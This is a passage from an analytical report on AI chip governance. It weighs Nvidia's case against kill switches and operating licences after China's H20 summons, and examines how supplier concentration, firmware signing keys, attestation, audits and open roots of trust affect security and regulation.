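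According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited as evidence US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said unnamed US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, also mentions the lawmakers' demands and allegations of serious security risks.

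Both points concern what Nvidia could do or what others wanted it to do. Huizenga had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier, but a bill to require location checks suggests that exported chips did not already have them. American researchers had written that remote shutdown was feasible. In a 2024 paper, Petrie wrote that the H100, a close relative of the H20, could probably support licences, but that Nvidia would first have to write new firmware. No one has published code, a network recording or a test result that shows a hidden shutdown function in an H20.

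Nvidia replied the same evening. A spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that the company's chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

Customers cannot easily verify this denial, because attestation would show only that the firmware came from Nvidia, the company under suspicion. Nvidia could make its denial more credible by publishing the firmware's source code, though outsiders would still have to trust Nvidia about the circuits.

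Geopolitechs points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The effect of the summons on Nvidia's sales is hard to isolate because US export rules also changed several times, Chinese chip makers were improving their products, and Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on American suppliers. The accusation did not close the market for good. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products under US licences in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, but it did so more than a year after the summons, and there is little reason to think the summons was the cause.

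### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Within days of the summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post responding to Chinese suspicions that such functions already existed and to American proposals to create them. Nvidia argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure, is a permanent flaw that the user cannot remove, and destroys trust in American technology. It concludes that GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

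Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip was meant to encrypt communications strongly while still letting the government read them through key escrow, in which the authorities hold copies of the keys. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

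Nvidia's comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker in one respect than the company suggests. Clipper gave the government access to private messages, but an operating licence gives a regulator no access to a customer's data. A flaw in a licence would mainly threaten the chip's ability to work, rather than secrecy as in Clipper's case, though a hospital or a bank may fear a shutdown as much as a leak.

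#### A single point of failure

Nvidia's first premise rests on "defense in depth", the common computer security principle of using several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring down a system. A function that can stop every chip is a weakness of that kind. The post lists systems that use Nvidia's GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems.

The published proposals would not affect most of those machines. CNAS recommends operating licences primarily for the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover. Designers can also remove some single points of failure. Petrie's security blocks operate independently of one another, the authoriser can keep copies of its keys in several places, and each licence can require signatures from two of three key holders. One holder could then lose a key without stopping any chips, and a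 thief with one key could not issue licences.

Nvidia already has a comparable power, since a malicious update carrying its signature could stop many chips. An operating licence would thus add a second point of failure to a system that already has one.

Nvidia can reply that one such weakness is a poor reason to create another, and that a licence fails in a more dangerous way. Suppose licences last seven days and every chip renews its licence daily. If the service that issues licences broke down for five days, no chips would stop, because each had at least six days left when the outage began, but an eight-day outage would stop them all. The chips would fail within about a day of one another, so a company could not move its work to spare ones. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would never work again. He proposes backups, licences that last for days and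 emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage.

Requiring both the United States and China to sign every licence would prevent either from secretly permitting forbidden work, but it would also let each shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Letting either country sign alone would remove that threat, but the agreement would lose most of its value.

#### A permanent flaw

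Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", which describes Petrie's 2025 design fairly well. The public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody can change them after manufacture, and a mistake in a security block could be fixed only by replacing the chip. Petrie would use several different kinds of block on each chip so that one mistake would not compromise them all, and would test the designs mathematically for errors.

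The premise is much weaker for a licensing function in firmware, because Nvidia regularly corrects its firmware with signed updates and could correct or remove the function in the same way. A government could also require the function to expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renewed it.

But an update helps only if the chip's owner installs it, and whether the owner wants to depends on the flaw. An honest company would install a fix at once if the flaw let outsiders shut down its chips, but a smuggler would keep the faulty version for as long as possible if the flaw let owners ignore their licences. Petrie therefore wants independent experts to test each version thoroughly before its release, and suggests paying researchers who report flaws privately.

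Moving a licence from firmware into the chip's circuits makes it harder for owners to defeat, but also harder to fix. The published designs could give a government an off-switch that Nvidia can fix within weeks or one that might withstand a well-funded smuggler, but not one that does both.

#### Trust in American technology

Supporters can fairly complain that Nvidia's post treats a declared licence as nearly the same as a secret backdoor. The company writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, which is true but does not apply to a function that the manufacturer describes in its contracts and whose code outsiders can inspect. Buyers could read the conditions under which a chip would stop and decide whether to accept them.

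The Clipper chip example supports Nvidia's argument about trust more strongly than its technical arguments. The US government announced the chip openly and explained its purpose, but users still distrusted it. If an off-switch is disclosed, buyers know that a foreign government can switch off their machines, and they may dislike that however honestly the government explains it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) made a similar argument in reply to the RAND and CNAS reports. It warned that the functions would raise costs for US chip makers, and that users at home and abroad would worry about Washington shutting down their computers on its own authority. It also predicted that US policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government demanded the same power over products in the United States.

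China's summons is evidence for this premise, since proposals and rumours alone prompted an official investigation, but it does not prove that customers would leave. A regulator in a rival state has political reasons to accuse Nvidia, and a cloud company in a country friendly to the United States might judge the risk differently. A company with no other source of comparable chips might also accept a licence it disliked.

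#### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that kill switches have serious drawbacks. To conclude that chips should never have kill switches, Nvidia would also need to show that the drawbacks outweigh any benefit, which it does not attempt in its post. The company says governments have many other tools to protect their countries, but it does not compare how well those tools work. The tools that existed in 2024 and 2025 did not prevent large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China.

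In the 2025 post, Nvidia also rejected the comparison between off-switches in chips and a phone's remote wipe, because remote wipe is an optional software feature that the user controls. It described its own monitoring software as used with customers' knowledge and consent. Nvidia is now making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, so those customers can refuse it only by buying from another supplier.

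Nvidia has a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, because Fleet Intelligence reports on a chip but cannot stop it. If the tool fails, a company loses some data about its machines, but they keep running. Still, the change weakens any objection based on consent. If agreeing to compulsory monitoring as a condition of purchase counts as consent, a government could argue that agreeing to an operating licence on the same terms does too. Nvidia would then have to rely on its stronger argument, that a function able to stop a chip is itself dangerous.

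### Who might accept a licence

US lawmakers have so far avoided the question of whether to require kill switches in AI chips. The Chip Security Act would not direct the Commerce Department to require them, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* interprets an earlier draft of the bill as ruling out functions that disable a chip without due process.

Supporters mostly propose narrower uses than a switch in every GPU. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences as an option for the future, if the risks from AI come to justify them or the chips go to less trusted owners. In a treaty, licences could make each side more confident that the other was complying. Petrie also sees a commercial use. A manufacturer might be allowed to sell licensed chips to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude, which would give both manufacturer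 and buyer a reason to accept the licensing function.

For such a buyer, the alternative to a chip with an off-switch is a slower chip from another supplier, or a smuggled one. A chip with an off-switch might therefore attract a university or company in a country that the US government considers risky. It would be hardest to sell in China, where the export controls matter most, because the Chinese regulator has already treated the possibility of a remote shutdown as a security threat.

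## What dependence on a few suppliers means for security

Most of the world's AI computing power comes from Nvidia's chips, so an off-switch in their firmware could stop most of it, and a mistake in that firmware would affect just as much.

### Who supplies AI computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. For example, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses this measure for shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

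| Designer | Computing power shipped (H100 equivalents) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The table leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon, so the true Chinese share is somewhat higher. It also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI is least confident about its estimate for Amazon, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

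*Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) still put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three fifths, while an August article on the Chinese news site Huxiu put its share of the accelerator market at about 90%. The difference probably comes from what each source counts. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia accounted for 38% of AI chips shipped, 61% of their computing power and 77% of their value. Nvidia's share by value rises to 87% without Google's and Amazon's chips, which at the time went mostly into those companies' own data centres.

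A regulator also has to choose among these measures. For example, a register covering only Nvidia's chips would have missed more than 60% of the chips shipped that quarter but less than 40% of the computing power.

The leading labs use different mixes of these chips. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the suppliers that the labs or their partners have disclosed. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists many of these suppliers.

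| Lab | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras; its own Jalapeño planned |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Mainly Google TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia; its own chip in design |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Nvidia, AMD, Meta's own |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Nvidia |

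The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Anthropic runs its models on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake, and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs.

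### Designers, manufacturers and key holders

The companies in the first table design the chips, though some share the work. According to Epoch AI's methodology notes, Google decides the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with the factory. Broadcom is also OpenAI's partner for Jalapeño, so Google and OpenAI both depend on it even though they compete.

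Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It supplies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Huawei is an exception and now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Samsung will make Anthropic's chip, so Anthropic may become another exception.

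A chip's designer normally controls the keys that sign its firmware. TSMC makes the H100, for example, but the H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A dishonest manufacturer could alter a chip's circuits, but without the keys it could not send an update to chips it had already delivered.

Each form of control affects different chips. TSMC can stop deliveries of new chips, and the US government already uses this power by restricting what foreign companies may make for Chinese customers with American tools and software. A designer can add a meter to its next generation of chips, but most owners won't have those chips for years. Whoever holds a signing key can change how existing chips work as soon as their owners install an update.

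A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would interrupt chip supplies from nearly every designer at once, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. A stolen signing key could endanger every chip that accepts code signed with it, even though supplies would continue.

### How concentration could help a government

Many proposals for governing AI through its hardware depend on the fact that a few companies design nearly all the chips. Those companies also decide what firmware the chips will accept, so a government that regulates the designers can reach most AI computing power without finding every data centre. Four American companies, all subject to US law, shipped 97% of the computing power in the first table.

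Rules for other groups would cover less AI computing power. The five labs in the second table used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. Five large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at that time, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Having few suppliers also makes it easier for a government to reward them for adding security features. In October 2023, BIS asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and wrote that it could exempt chips with this hardware from some export controls. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a list of security features and promise that new restrictions will not apply to chips that have them. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to develop the features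 before any law required them.

CNAS describes a feature that would use the suppliers' control over the interconnect to let chips exchange data at high speed only within a group of limited size. The exporter could change the limit as AI methods changed. A buyer could use the chips for ordinary work but could not easily combine thousands of them to train a leading model.

How much of this power a government would have in practice depends on who designs future chips and whether owners of existing chips install the firmware.

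#### Labs that design their own chips

Chip design is attracting new companies, partly because Nvidia's profits are high. Huxiu puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75% and cites a count of about 150 start-ups with more than 200 AI chip designs in total. Few of these start-ups are likely to supply large clusters soon. AI labs' own chip projects matter more, although Anthropic's chip design team has only 15 people, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic & OpenAI Use AI to Design AI Chips* (2026).

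If OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in designing their own chips, a US regulator will have to deal with six large American designers instead of four. That should not be a serious obstacle, but a lab that signs its own firmware will also write the software that reports on its work. OpenAI could not change the count if Nvidia's firmware counted the operations on its rented GPUs, but it could sign firmware for its own chip that undercounted them.

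Google is already in this position. It holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A TPU's attestation can show a regulator that the chip runs the firmware Google chose, but the regulator would have to examine the code to learn whether that firmware reports accurately.

#### Chinese chips

The United States can't order Huawei to put a meter in its chips. Even a share as small as Huawei's 2.9% can matter, because rules on training set a fixed number of operations, not a share of the world's total. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations needed about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Huawei's chips from a single quarter could theoretically handle four such runs at once. In practice they might handle fewer, because the conversion into H100 equivalents ignores memory, interconnect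 and software, and many buyers share the chips.

CNAS warns that export controls give foreign companies a reason to remove American suppliers from their supply chains. Using these suppliers to govern AI could have the same effect, because each new restriction in Nvidia's firmware would give foreign buyers another reason to prefer a chip without it, even a slower one.

#### Older chips

A rule for new chips would soon cover most computing power, because the total is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continues, chips more than T years old will make up a share of

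1 / 3.3^T

of all the computing power ever sold. That is 30% after one year and 9% after two. A rule that applied only to new chips would therefore cover about 91% of the total two years after it took effect.

The older chips would remain, though. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, including about 4.3 million actual H100s and H200s. Those 4.3 million would be enough for almost 150 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. A government trying to slow the growth of AI computing could perhaps ignore the older chips, but one trying to prevent even a single forbidden training run would have to apply the rule to them too.

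Nvidia can update the firmware on Hopper chips, so it could add new functions to many of them. The roughly one million A100 and A800 chips sold since 2022 belong to a generation that came before Nvidia offered confidential computing on GPUs. They make up less than 2% of the total.

#### Owners who refuse updates

Even honest owners may put off an update, because installing new firmware interrupts work and can introduce new faults. Nvidia ships its drivers and GSP firmware together, so an owner who wants the latest driver must also take the latest firmware. This gives little reason to update to a smuggler who is satisfied with the software already on the machine.

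CNAS points out that operating licences would let a supplier insist on updates. If a chip needed a new licence every few weeks, the supplier could require the latest firmware to be installed before renewing it. This would work for chips that leave the factory with the licensing function, but not for chips whose owners refuse to install it.

Concentrated ownership makes it easier to get AI chips updated. The five American companies that own 71% of AI computing power have lawyers, auditors and valuable government contracts, and a US regulator could order them to update their chips. Refusal to update is a bigger problem among the owners of the other 29%, who include nearly everyone the export controls are meant to stop.

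### When many customers have the same flaw

A mistake in a supplier's software can affect thousands of companies, and if the code is closed, they all have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, a program that gives containers access to a GPU. A container is an isolated package of software, and cloud companies often run containers from several customers on one machine. The flaw could have let one customer take over the machine and read other customers' data and models. Nvidia rated its severity at 9.0 out of 10, and Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Wiz had reported the flaw on 17 May, and Nvidia announced the fix on 15 July.

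Nvidia publishes the toolkit's source code, which did not prevent this flaw but did let customers with skilled engineers check the repair. Checking was worthwhile because Nvidia's September 2024 fix for a similar flaw in the same program was incomplete, and a second fix followed in February 2025.

A flaw in AMD's server processors scored lower on the usual severity scale, at 7.2 out of 10, but it undermined the signature check. The affected CPUs could accept microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, that AMD had never approved. Only someone who already controlled the machine could exploit the flaw, but confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such a person. Nvidia's version of confidential computing needs a CPU from AMD or Intel.

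Google's security researchers reported the flaw, which affected several generations of processors, to AMD in September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix 83 days later, and the two companies disclosed the flaw publicly in February 2025. Until the fix arrived, a customer who checked an attestation from one of these CPUs could have seen the newest approved version and wrongly concluded that the machine was safe.

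These cases don't show that AMD or Nvidia writes worse code than its customers would. A large supplier can afford specialists that a university or start-up can't, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Concentration probably makes serious flaws rarer in each customer's systems, but a flaw that does occur affects many customers at once.

### The theft from Nvidia in 2022

A stolen signing key can do more harm than most flaws, because it lets a thief produce software that other people's machines trust. In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' login details and some confidential company information.

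The group demanded that Nvidia remove the limit it had placed on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards, and later that it release its drivers as open source. Nvidia published its kernel modules in May of that year, but nobody has shown that the theft influenced the decision.

The data that Lapsus$ released included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign software for Windows. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. Even Windows users who had never bought an Nvidia product were at risk, because their computers accepted the signature too.

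The stolen certificates were not the keys for GPU firmware, and nobody has reported a theft of those keys. Such a theft would be harder to fix, because Microsoft could block the certificates by updating Windows, while a chip's public key, or the key's fingerprint, is fixed in read-only memory or fuses. The computer maker MSI faced this problem in 2023, when criminals published private keys that protect the start-up of some of its computers. MSI could not replace the matching fingerprints in machines it had already sold.

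Chip designers can prepare for such a theft by including several public keys in each chip, along with fuses that permanently retire a leaked key. Attestation would also help, because a thief's firmware would have a different fingerprint from any version Nvidia had published. A verifier would detect the difference as long as the part of the chip that takes the measurements was still running Nvidia's code.

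### The supplier's conflict of interest

Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its GPUs, publishes the reference values and runs the attestation service. RFC 9334, an internet standard for attestation, describes several of these as separate roles that different organisations can take. Because Nvidia fills them all, passing attestation means that the chip is running what Nvidia says it should run.

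A hospital that rents GPUs can often accept relying on Nvidia's closed firmware. Its main worry is that the cloud company might read patient records, and Nvidia has no obvious reason to help it do so. Nvidia also has a strong interest in catching altered firmware, because tampering would damage its reputation.

Nvidia's interest in reporting truthfully is less clear when the truth would cost it money. For example, it would have to report a flaw in its own firmware, or tell a regulator that a large customer's chips had failed a check. It has also invested in some of its largest customers, including OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. For much the same reason, CSET wants a third party to run the servers for location checks.

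A government could also pressure a supplier. For example, the US government could order Nvidia to sign a special version of the firmware for one foreign customer, and Nvidia might not be allowed to disclose it. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but an attestation could not rule it out, just as it could not rule out what China suspects about the H20.

Having another company run the attestation service would solve only part of the problem. An independent verifier could refuse to hide a failed check and could notice if Nvidia issued different reference values to different customers. But it could not tell whether the approved firmware was sound unless someone outside Nvidia had read it.

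### Outside audits

An auditor can review a supplier's source code under a confidentiality agreement, so the supplier does not have to publish it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, started a programme for such reviews in 2023 with support from Google and Microsoft. An approved security company examines the firmware and publishes a short signed report listing the remaining problems and the hash of the version examined.

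The hash connects the audit to attestation. A customer can compare it with the measurement a device reports to confirm that the device runs the version the auditor read. Without the hash, a supplier could show the auditor one version and install another.

Audits find mistakes. Google's researchers reviewed the security processor in AMD's server CPUs with AMD's cooperation and published the results in 2022, after AMD had fixed the flaws they found. But an audit goes out of date quickly when each driver release brings new firmware, and even a good auditor can miss a flaw or a well-hidden function. The supplier also usually pays the auditor, which creates a smaller conflict of interest.

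Suppliers have published much less about audits of the firmware inside AI chips. Nvidia may well commission private audits, but outsiders have to take its word for the results. A regulator could change this by requiring an audit report for each major firmware version, which would be practical because there are only a handful of suppliers. CNAS recommends that the US standards agency, NIST, develop common security standards for AI hardware, and auditors could use these as a checklist.

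Apple has gone further with the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the fingerprint of every software version those servers run, in a public log where outsiders can detect deleted or altered entries. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches the log. Apple still writes and signs all the software, but it could not easily prepare a secret version for one customer, because it would have to publish that version's fingerprint or phones would refuse the server. Nvidia could adopt the same system for firmware without changing its chips.

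### Open designs for the root of trust

Two projects have published complete designs for a root of trust, which anyone can inspect.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, a small security block that designers can build into larger chips, such as CPUs or accelerators. It holds the chip's secret keys, measures the firmware at start-up and signs attestations. Google and several partners developed OpenTitan, which can serve as a separate security chip on a circuit board and check firmware before the main processor starts. Factory production of OpenTitan chips began in 2025.

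Openness is especially useful for the root of trust because it is small and rarely changes, so outsiders can study it thoroughly. Rival companies or governments can also examine the same design, though they would still have to take some finished chips apart.

An open root of trust such as Caliptra doesn't make the rest of the chip open. Caliptra could accurately measure a closed 60-megabyte firmware file and sign the result, but nobody outside the supplier would learn more about what the file does. The supplier would also keep its signing key. Caliptra therefore helps more with doubts about whether a measurement can be trusted than with doubts about the firmware itself.

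Caliptra is part of a chip's circuitry, so it can't be added to chips already in use. The H100's root of trust is Nvidia's own closed design. All four of Caliptra's founders design AI chips, but joining the project doesn't commit a company to using Caliptra in any particular product, and there is little public evidence that the accelerators now in data centres include it.

### More than one key holder

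A chip could require signatures from several organisations before it accepted new firmware. Suppose three organisations hold keys, any two must sign, and each has a 5% chance of losing its key to thieves over some period. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves obtain at least two keys is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 5% if a single organisation holds the only key. The real improvement would be smaller if all three used the same security software, or if one government could give orders to all of them.

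Extra signatures would also address the conflict of interest, as long as the other key holders examined the firmware before signing. A holder that signed everything automatically would protect against theft but not against a dishonest supplier. But examination takes time, and customers would remain exposed to a known flaw while they waited. If the holders were rival governments, one might delay a repair for political reasons. Supervisors would probably need a faster review for emergencies, and anyone hoping to get a harmful update approved would try to use it.

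Caliptra's design lets both the chip's maker and its owner sign Caliptra's own firmware, so the maker cannot change that firmware without the owner's approval. This protects the owner from the supplier, but a regulator that distrusted both would need its own key. Nothing Nvidia has published suggests that its GPUs require any signature besides Nvidia's.

### Buying from several suppliers

Large labs already use chips from several suppliers, mostly to get more computing power at a better price. How this affects security depends on what a lab wants to protect.

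Suppose a lab uses three kinds of chip, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three kinds are affected is only 0.1%, so the lab can almost always keep some of its machines running. But if it keeps a copy of its model on every kind of chip, a thief needs a flaw in only one of them. The chance that at least one kind has a flaw is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Spreading work across suppliers makes a complete shutdown much less likely but the theft of a model more likely. A lab can get most of the benefit without the added risk by keeping its most valuable models only on the chips it trusts most.

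Different brands can also have the same weakness because they share suppliers. Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño both depend on Broadcom, and both Nvidia and AMD depend on TSMC. Servers for all kinds of accelerators use CPUs and management chips from a few other companies. A lab that buys from three designers may have only one source for some of these parts.

A regulator may be better off with four or six suppliers than with one, because it could compare their security practices and require the others to match the best. Customers could also leave a supplier that handled a flaw badly. If there were fifty suppliers, the regulator would have trouble auditing them all.
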